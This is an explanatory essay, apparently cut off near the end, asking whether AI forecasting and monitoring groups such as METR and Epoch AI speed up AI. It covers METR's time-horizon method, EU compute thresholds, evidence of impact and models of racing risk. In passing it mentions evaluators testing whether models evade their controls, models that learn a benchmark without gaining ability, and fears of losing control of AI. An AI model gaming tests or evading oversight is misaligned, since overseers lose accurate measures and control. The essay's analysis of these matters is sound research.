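# Do AI forecasting and progress-monitoring organizations speed up the AI they track?

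## What these organizations publish and why some think it does harm

Progress-monitoring organizations measure AI systems, or the computing power, data and money that go into them, and publish the results. Several also forecast when AI will be able to do most of the work that people do. Most are nonprofits or research projects, but two of the best known are companies, and one belongs to the British government. They justify the work in roughly the same way, saying that governments, businesses and the public will cope better with powerful AI if they have advance warning. Critics argue that AI developers and their investors read the same publications and build faster because of them, which would leave the world less time to prepare.

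The best-known publication of this kind is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For each AI model, the chart shows the release date and the length of software task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has risen steeply since 2019.

Suppose three people look at the chart. A legislator with an AI bill in committee sees that models that could do a few minutes' work in 2023 can now do a full working day's, and decides that the bill can't wait for the next session. A manager at an AI laboratory sees a competitor's model above her company's latest one and moves a team onto long coding tasks. An investor extends the trend by three years and concludes that data centers are cheap at today's prices. None of them has misread the chart, and the manager is one of its intended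 readers, since METR says it publishes for the public, governments and companies.

The three are invented, but they have real counterparts. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over the chart, and the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic competing to beat each other's scores on it. Sequoia Capital's essay *2026* calls the performance of AI systems on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". The venture capital firm extends METR's trend to project that by 2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take a human expert a full day, and by 2037 tasks that take a century. METR's president, Chris Painter, addressed a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have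 done, though his subject was incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) rather than the chart.

### Four products and who makes them

Trend data show how an AI input or capability changes over time. Epoch AI, the main supplier of trend data on inputs, is a nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting facts about machine learning models. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it now keeps databases of AI chips, data centers, investment and the computing power that developers use to train each model. METR's chart provides trend data on capability.

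A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people score and compare AI systems. Epoch AI also makes benchmarks, and its best known is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs benchmarks to help developers and businesses choose between models. It also sells access to its data. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription for small organizations at $417 a month per seat, and a package for large ones that includes forecasts of the market for computing power.

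Model evaluations examine what a particular model can do and what might go wrong with it. An evaluator may use a benchmark, but may also spend weeks trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack, say, or to evade its controls. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK Cabinet Office, exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading systems before and after release, on a budget of £66 million a year, and gives away some of its testing software. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

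The last product is the timeline forecast, a dated or probabilistic prediction of when AI will reach a stated capability. Four organizations produce these by quite different methods:

- AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a line of surveys that this research project, led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. Its respondents have published at top AI conferences and journals. In the 2023 round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey of the year before.
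- The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make predictions more accurate. A grant of $1,071,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, supports its standing panel of AI experts, who forecast capabilities, adoption and economic effects.
- Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter a probability and the site combines the answers. It has collected over 1.9 million predictions on about 10,000 questions, many of them nothing to do with AI.
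- The AI Futures Project writes scenarios, which are detailed stories of how the coming years might go, and builds forecasting models. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Its best-known scenario is called *AI 2027*.

These products overlap. Anyone can turn trend data into a forecast by extending the line, as Sequoia Capital did, and an evaluation of one model adds another point to a trend.

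### How a time horizon is computed

METR's chart plots each model's time horizon on the vertical axis. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

They began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

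To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR had no human attempts for 21 tasks and estimated their lengths itself.

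Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and every try counts as a success or a failure. Longer tasks defeat models more often, and the researchers fit a curve to that decline, separately for each model:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives the model's $\beta$, which sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and its time horizon, $h$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the curve crosses 50% there.

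For a hypothetical model with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 1, the formula reduces to 60 / (60 + $t$), with $t$ in minutes. The model's chance of success is 60/75, or 80%, on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task, and 60/300, or 20%, on a four-hour task. Its "80% time horizon" is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

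To get the trend line, Kwa and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A successor to the made-up model, released 207 days later, exactly on trend and with the same $\beta$, would have a two-hour horizon and a 33% chance on the four-hour task, up from 20%. That is a large gain in seven months, though smaller than "doubled" suggests. When Kwa and colleagues extended the trend, the horizon reached one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that the trend might change and might not hold for real jobs.

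Two features of the method matter to anyone acting on the chart. First, the chart measures tasks by how long they take someone new to the work. When METR gave some of its own software fixes to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. Second, "half the time" is an average across tasks on which results vary widely. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

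The slope of the trend has held up better than the estimates for individual models. A task suite that is easy for AI raises every model's horizon together, so the slope changes little. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. But the suite had too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. By May 2026, METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

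METR changed its tasks in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) mention the difficulty of measurement in the second half of the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

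### The makers' case

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, makes the broadest argument for publishing in *What is Epoch?* (2025). He writes that, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about AI, while policymakers, journalists and other industries get a partial and late view. He argues that publishing narrows this gap, and that if everyone knows more, "we will make better decisions on average".

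METR is more alarmed and makes a narrower argument. It warns that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and that events might move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. It therefore sees a need for "evidence-backed early warnings" and for independent institutions able to check what developers are doing about the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute reasons that every decision rests on a prediction, so more accurate predictions should lead to better decisions. The AI Futures Project thinks that human-level AI may be only a few years off and that the world isn't ready. It hopes to help policymakers, safety researchers, the public, AI companies and AI entrepreneurs make sense of what is coming.

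The broad version of the argument has a gap, because good information helps people pursue whatever goals they already have. Epoch AI's data helps a regulator who wants fewer accidents, but it also helps a company that wants to build the most capable model first. Whether decisions improve "on average" depends on which readers gain most from the information and what they want. METR's version requires only that some warnings reach people who can act on them, and that those warnings do enough good to justify whatever help the same publication gives developers.

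### Four ways publication could speed AI up

Critics fear acceleration, meaning that powerful AI arrives earlier than it would have without the publication. Their charge contains four separate claims, though people often present it as one, and any of the four could be true while the others are false.

Public comparisons of AI progress may push rivals to race. A laboratory that can't see its competitors' progress can assume it has time, but one that can see it may be less willing to spend another month on safety testing. Governments that compare their country's models with a foreign power's may react the same way. The effect depends on who reads the comparison. A METR study of November 2026 estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, probably mostly because AI was now doing some of the research. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards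 Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) that the study had moved many people towards expecting powerful AI sooner. He responded that society could stop the laboratories, but a competitor could just as easily conclude from the study that Anthropic was pulling away.

Developers may try to raise a benchmark score even if they have no rivals. A benchmark gives a team that wants to make its model better at mathematics a number to check every day. The team runs the model, studies its failures, trains it on similar problems and runs it again. This speeds up AI only if the model's real ability improves along with its score. If the model has only learned the test, the score misleads the public, which is a different harm and doesn't bring powerful AI any sooner.

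Investors may spend more on AI because METR's trend has held for six years. Leading models need enormous quantities of chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for before the model exists. The Indian Express suggests that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say METR's chart is holding up the global stock market. That claim is rhetorical, and companies with paying customers have other reasons to buy chips. Sequoia Capital's essay is better evidence for the narrower claim that professional investors use the trend when they argue about where to invest, but it doesn't identify any investment made as a result.

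Finally, these organizations may draw people into building AI who would otherwise have done something else. A forecast that machines will outperform humans at everything by mid-century can persuade some students to work in the field. Some of them will work on safety and some will join the laboratories. The organizations' own staff may also move into building AI, and they take with them a great deal of knowledge about what makes AI systems improve. For example, four people left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work.

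Even if all four claims were true, acceleration would trouble only someone who thinks faster AI progress is worse. For people who share METR's fears, an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research and lawmaking. Others expect AI to bring mostly prosperity and want it soon, so they would see proof that a chart sped up progress as a reason to fund it. Even they may object to racing, if it leads a company to skip safety tests in order to build powerful AI first. People with both views work in this field. Sevilla writes that Epoch AI's staff are split on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that the organization itself is "decidedly neutral" on the question. It will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, so long as their main purpose is public understanding.

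## Identifying who uses the information and which decisions it changes

Sevilla says that Epoch AI exists to improve public understanding, but understanding does good only if somebody then acts differently. A regulator can understand AI very well and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anyone judging one of these organizations therefore has to trace particular decisions, which takes four steps:

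1. Name the user. "Policymakers" is too vague, but a committee, an agency or a named official will do.
2. Name a decision that the user made.
3. Find a document showing that the information entered the decision, such as a memo, an impact assessment or the text of a rule.
4. Ask whether the decision would have been different without the information.

In the invented example, a legislator saw METR's chart and decided that her AI bill couldn't wait. She passes step 3 if a committee memo reproduces the chart. The chart still changed nothing if the party leadership had already set the date of the vote, but it made a difference if the memo persuaded two colleagues who had wanted to wait.

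Most of the public evidence covers only steps well before step 4. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) counts 107 notable mentions in media and reports, and 987,000 active website users. It also prints a page of testimonials that Epoch AI selected from its own survey. This evidence shows that people read and like the work. It can't show that reading it did good, because the user count would include any laboratory manager who visited the site to look for a competitor's weak spot.

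A panel of experts writes the International AI Safety Report for governments and updated it in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, Epoch contributed to the series when it was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that the series cites the institute's research prominently. The panel makes no decisions itself, so to show that the data changed one, someone would have to find a government that acted on a passage in the report that depended on the data.

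### Compute thresholds in law

It is easier to document how laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is among the most capable. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. US President Biden set the first compute threshold in any country, at $10^{26}$ operations, in an executive order of October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes that President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

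A developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days and $10^{26}$ in about 290. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the two by cost in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He reckoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

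*Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's science service, is the best place to check whether Epoch AI's data led the EU to choose $10^{25}$, because Sevilla co-wrote it. Erben, Negele and colleagues write only that legislators "likely" chose the number to capture the most advanced models of the time. That is a guess about the legislators' intentions, and it doesn't credit Epoch AI with the number.

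The data is more relevant to the later decision about whether to move the threshold. For that, the Commission needs to know how many models are above it, and Epoch AI keeps a count. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's performance, using benchmark scores for language models. This is a reasonable way to count models, but it is awkward for a regulator who wants to use compute as an early sign of capability, because these compute estimates are themselves based on capability.

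Other researchers have used the data to make forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses Epoch AI's list of notable models as its main dataset and forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ by the end of 2028. It also considers $10^{26}$, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule.

Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to make their own projection for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, too wide a range to be of much help to an official deciding how many evaluators to hire. Erben and colleagues still recommended raising the threshold to $10^{26}$, because the existing one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced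 models.

This case has a user (the Commission), a decision (whether to raise the threshold) and a document, but the fourth step is missing. The study carries a notice that it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the science service in question, says its expert pool's work informed the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, but "informed" could mean a rewritten clause or a briefing that nobody used. A decision to raise the threshold that cited the study's projections would be much better evidence. The obligations are still in force, since Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments didn't suspend or defer them.

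Correcting the threshold once would also do only limited good. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grows four- to five-fold a year. At that rate compute grows tenfold in roughly 17 to 20 months, so about as many models would soon exceed a threshold of $10^{26}$ as exceed $10^{25}$ now. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year, and a continuing supply of data would matter more for those reviews than it did for choosing the original number.

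### Laboratories

The most direct statement of use by a developer comes from Google DeepMind. It commissioned Epoch AI to develop a method for comparing models tested on different benchmarks, and the two organizations wrote the paper, nicknamed "Rosetta Stone", together. If two students sit different exams, a third student who sits both can show which exam was harder. In the same way, researchers can put many models on one scale if enough of them have been tested on overlapping benchmarks. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote for Epoch AI's impact report that the company uses the approach to understand its internal models, and that this "supports a wide variety of decision-making".

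This is first-hand testimony about a named user, but Shah doesn't name any decision. That matters because a company that understands its internal models better can use the knowledge to choose safeguards or to choose what to improve next. He adds that colleagues are extending the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, and that he isn't sure they'll use the result. If they used it to strengthen a safeguard early, that would be a clear benefit. For now, the case shows only that the method is useful to a developer.

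Safety frameworks link measurement to action more specifically. In an "if-then commitment", a developer promises a response, such as improving its security or pausing training, if a model reaches a stated capability. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy pointed out that such promises depend on accurate evaluations and worried that evaluations weren't good enough yet.

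Part of the trouble is that existing tests are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that can't do the preliminary steps of a cyberattack almost certainly can't carry out the whole attack, but nobody knows whether a model that can do them could manage the rest. The developer still has to argue about what such a result means, and it has a financial stake in the answer. It can also change the commitment, since it wrote it.

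According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American AI safety institutes used METR's tasks, along with two other benchmarks, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This passes step 3 for the decision about what to test, but not for the decision most people care about, which is whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Passing step 3 for that decision would require an example of a company delaying a release or adding a safeguard after seeing the results.

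The calls to slow AI down in 2026 look like promising evidence, since METR hopes for warnings that lead laboratories to slow down, but it remains an open question whether anybody's published trend data prompted Dario Amodei's September essay or the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the essay to request third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. His request shows that he sees a use for bodies like METR. Any outside organization would find it hard to claim credit for influencing him, because he can see his own company's unreleased models. Legislators and the public can't, so a published chart is more likely to change their minds than his.

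### Funders

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance and policy work at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote in the same set of testimonials that AI timelines are a "key crux" for the organization's grantmaking strategy. His team was updating its own analysis of timelines and often took numbers for it from Epoch AI's reports.

This could change a grant. For example, a scholarship that takes six years to produce a researcher is a good use of money if powerful AI is twenty years away, but a poor one if it is four years away. Muehlhauser doesn't mention a grant that changed, though. A funder could check whether Epoch AI's figures affect its decisions by replacing them with the next-best estimates, rerunning the analysis and seeing whether the ranking of grants changes. If it doesn't, the figures made the analysis tidier but didn't change where the money went.

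Some testimonials come from people who pass the information on. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to set a number in his team's forecasting model. A policy specialist in Germany used its database of computing clusters for a report that informed conversations with senior officials. These are real uses, but a tally of benefits should count each one only once, when somebody makes a decision based on the information. Epoch AI also sold consultations in 2025 to the AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and two investment firms. These clients presumably expected to use what they learned, but the purchases don't show for what.

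The most complete publicly documented case of forecasts influencing a funder's decision began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent prediction records) about threats to humanity. They expected AI systems to reach top marks on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their disagreements about AI's dangers also turned out to rest on questions those benchmarks couldn't settle. The institute's chief executive says in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that the public write-up cites the tournament.

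The funder has issued two such invitations, and he doesn't specify which he means. If he means the one from November 2023, the chain extends to the British and American institutes, because it funded some of the benchmarks they used. This case has a user, a decision and, by his account, a document. There is also some evidence for step 4, because the institute heard that the tournament "played a role". That evidence is second-hand and comes from an organization whose expert panel the same funder pays for, but it's still more than most of the other cases have.

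### The case that forecasts rarely change decisions

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* is the main published attack on the idea that forecasts lead to better decisions. It comes from someone who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction platform, for about a year. The critic says that effective altruists, who try to direct charity to wherever it does most good, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. Other causes they support have freed hens from cages and saved about 200,000 people from dying of malaria, but the critic can find no case where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters. The critic accepts that forecasting was a reasonable long shot to fund, but argues that funders should stop because it hasn't produced results.

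The critic also points out that funders have mostly paid for platforms and tools. If forecasts were useful in themselves, the critic argues, funders would mostly be buying answers to important questions.

In a long reply, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and has reached senior US national security officials, but that he can't publish most of the details. He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and providers of public data, whose benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure. Among other concessions, he says the impact of forecasting has been "far from the dream" he had for it.

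Not all commenters were satisfied. One thought the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the institute. Another objected that a forecast can inform a policy without improving it. Both are asking for step 4. The institute replies that it has shown confidential case studies to its funders, who can judge for themselves. That is a fair answer to funders, but it is not much use to anyone else because they can't see the case studies.

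An economist who works on a platform for social science predictions suggested estimating the effect by working out what share of an organization's budget forecasts inform, and then how much of that share they redirect. If an agency spends $1 billion, forecasts inform 2% of it, and they redirect a tenth of that, they have moved $2 million. An auditor could trace the money these percentages describe, so the critic's distrust of any estimate that multiplies a small percentage by a big number seems too hasty here. The difficulty is that somebody has to trace the money and then show that the $2 million went somewhere better.

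*Why forecasting fails decision makers* explains why the effect might be small even when the forecasts are good. It was written by a former adviser at the British Treasury who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization. On this account, officials often don't know which risks to look at, so they haven't asked the questions that forecasters answer with precise probabilities. If a percentage does go into a minister's briefing, a senior official may send it back as too technical. Dozens of officials had heard of the big forecasting reports or been told about them, and most laughed and said they had no time.

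The Swift Centre's director still thinks forecasting is worth doing, but for a different reason. In the director's view, the benefit comes when two people in a meeting write down their probabilities, find that they are 40 points apart, and have to explain themselves. A published forecast can't prompt that discussion on its own. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, whose author knew of few successes, reaches a compatible conclusion about what an impactful forecast requires: the question must bear on a decision, the forecast must be accurate and trusted, and the decision-maker must be willing to use it.

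Some forecasters don't claim to help with decisions directly. In the discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor to annual surveys of AI predictions said the surveys were meant to give everyone a shared view of how fast AI is moving compared with expectations, and to find out who predicts well. This aim is coherent, but it makes the benefit very hard to demonstrate, and a funder who accepts it should know that the four steps will probably never show one.

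Judging by the public evidence, the critic is mostly right about decisions. The $100 million is weaker evidence, because much of it paid for general-purpose platforms that have little to do with AI. A funder considering one of the organizations discussed here should ask to see the confidential cases, and ask the people who made those decisions what they would have done without the information.

### How well forecasts have served their users

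A user who does act on a forecast needs it to be roughly right. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that its median expert substantially underestimated AI progress, and its chief executive writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that he has been "underwhelmed" by both experts and superforecasters on this subject. Someone who planned around the median expert's forecast would have prepared too late, which these organizations exist to prevent.

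Assuming that everything will come sooner than the experts say would have helped users predict benchmark scores, but it may not help with other questions. The chief executive mentions exceptions, including studies of how much AI helps people with a task, and he regards the record on adoption, social effects and risk as unclear so far. A government that assumed earlier dates for everything might predict the technology correctly but badly misjudge when it would affect employment. The institute hopes to identify the individuals who forecast AI best, which would be more useful than an average known to be wrong in one direction.

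A more basic problem with long-range surveys is that the answers depend heavily on the question. Open Philanthropy noted that machine-learning experts surveyed in 2023 gave a date for the automation of all tasks about seventy years earlier than their date for the automation of all occupations, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. That gap is much larger than the AI Impacts survey's thirteen-year shift between one round and the next. The Swift Centre's director says that decision-makers don't care whether a forecaster is 2% more accurate than a rival, which is surely correct, but they ought to care about a seventy-year gap.

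Extending a trend line avoids the problem of wording, but the trend can change. Epoch AI reports that its capabilities index helped it identify a possible acceleration around April 2024. Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have predicted too little progress, and would have learned this only after enough new models had come out to show the change.

The forecasts have done better on narrower questions. The tournament's prediction that AI would soon exhaust the existing benchmarks has held up at least in part. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was reporting that models had reached or nearly reached the ceiling on some of the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk. A funder learned from this forecast that its benchmarks would soon stop being useful, in time to pay for new ones, even though the forecast did not cover when powerful AI would arrive.

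## Judging whether the information makes a race more dangerous

Figures that help a legislator prepare can also show two rivals how close they are to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which rivals are often safer without this information.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, $c$, between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. The team then picks a safety level, $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

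A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows every team's capability.

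### Two teams that can see each other

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader picks safety level $s$, the follower can overtake only by picking a level just below $s - \Delta$. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be almost exactly $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it expects $(1 - e)s$. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

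$$s - \Delta > (1 - e)s, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad s > \Delta / e.$$

The highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake is $\Delta / e$, or 1 if the lead $\Delta$ is larger than $e$. For smaller leads, the probability of disaster is $1 - \Delta / e$.

If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is wide, at 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. With a narrow gap of 0.05, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. A leader with the narrow gap can't insist on complete safety, because the follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.95, which it prefers to the payoff of 0.5 it would get from the leader's success. The leader would have to lower its safety level slightly to regain the lead, the follower would lower its own again, and they would continue down to 0.1.

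So news about the gap can be calming or dangerous, depending on what the gap is. To find out whether knowledge is harmful overall, Armstrong and colleagues average the risk across all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity, $e$ | Maximum capability, $\mu$ | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
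|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When $\mu$ is 3, differences in capability can be up to three times the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution, and seeing the rival's capability doubles the risk for bitter enemies. When $\mu$ is 1, seeing the rival's capability doesn't change the risk for bitter enemies, and it lowers the risk for teams with an enmity of 0.5.

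The risk doubles because publicity changes which races are dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when the other team is weak too. Once both capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, including one between two strong teams. When $\mu$ is large, close races are more common than races between two weak teams. The case where publicity raises the risk by the largest proportion also has a lower risk than the case below it, so a critic who says that publicity "doubles the danger" should add that the risk was fairly small to begin with.

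### When the leader can still lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model, applied it to two states and let the one with the lower score win sometimes. If the states' scores are $k_A$ and $k_B$, then

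$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-m(k_A - k_B)\big)}$$

The new quantity, $m$, is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead results in a win. A state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time if $m$ is 1, 65% if $m$ is 6, and 99% if $m$ is 50. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the earlier one.

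Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins the race. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a $\mu$ of 1.44, public knowledge made the race safer when decisiveness ($m$) was below 6 and more dangerous when it was higher. A state gains little by dropping precautions if the result depends largely on luck, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to compete.

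Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it spent heavily on it. If AI is similar, an organization that expects powerful AI within two or three years should be more careful about ranking the competitors than one that thinks several breakthroughs are still missing.

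Models give different results on whether a wide gap between competitors makes a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyzes when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. According to a summary of that work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The high-enmity result is the opposite of the two-team result above, so a chart that shows one country far ahead isn't necessarily reassuring.

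Evidence of danger may not slow the competitors either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because coming second is so bad for them. If this model is right, METR's early warnings will slow the race only if they reach an outside authority, such as a legislature, that can restrain every competitor.

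### How well the models fit these organizations

All these models concern a rival's underlying capability, which the rival could otherwise keep secret. METR's chart mostly covers AI systems that companies have already released, and a competitor can buy access to those and test them itself. Having the results on one scale is convenient for a laboratory manager, but much more useful to a minister or an investor who couldn't run the tests. The manager learns little from the chart about what a competitor will release next.

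Some other publications fit the models better. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state's capability comes from resources such as its wealth and military spending. Epoch AI's databases of chips and data centers describe such resources, so they can show what a rival could build before it builds anything. METR's study of the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic also gave competitors information they couldn't have got by testing a released model. A trend for the whole field doesn't reveal who is ahead, but it may change how competitors think about the race in two other ways.

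First, it can show them that their resources are useful for building better AI. In the table above, risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to that condition, because organizations knew how much money and talent they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A chart showing six years of steady progress makes it much easier to believe that more chips will produce better AI. The leading developers could learn this from their own training runs, so the chart probably matters more for governments and companies that haven't yet joined the race. Neither model covers new competitors joining, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model every extra team raises the risk when capabilities are public.

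Second, a trend or forecast can persuade people that the race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect fast progress are likely to believe that small leads matter, and may cut safety needlessly if the expectation is wrong. Their example was the excitement over large language models, which they contrasted with experts' view that human-level AI was decades away. The example is weaker now, because those experts turned out to be too cautious about the pace of progress. But believing that the race is decisive could still lead states to cut corners on safety, whether or not the belief is correct.

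*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects every competitor equally, when a company might expect a rival's accident to ruin mainly the rival. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, or the decisiveness of their race, so the percentages in the table are only illustrations. The models cover how carefully people build AI but don't predict when it will arrive.

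They support a specific worry about publications that show bitter rivals nearly tied late in a race, when a small lead is likely to decide the outcome. They give much less support to a general objection to measuring AI progress, because in many of the cases they cover, publicity makes the race safer.

### The missile gap

The United States has forecast a rival's progress in a dangerous technology before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

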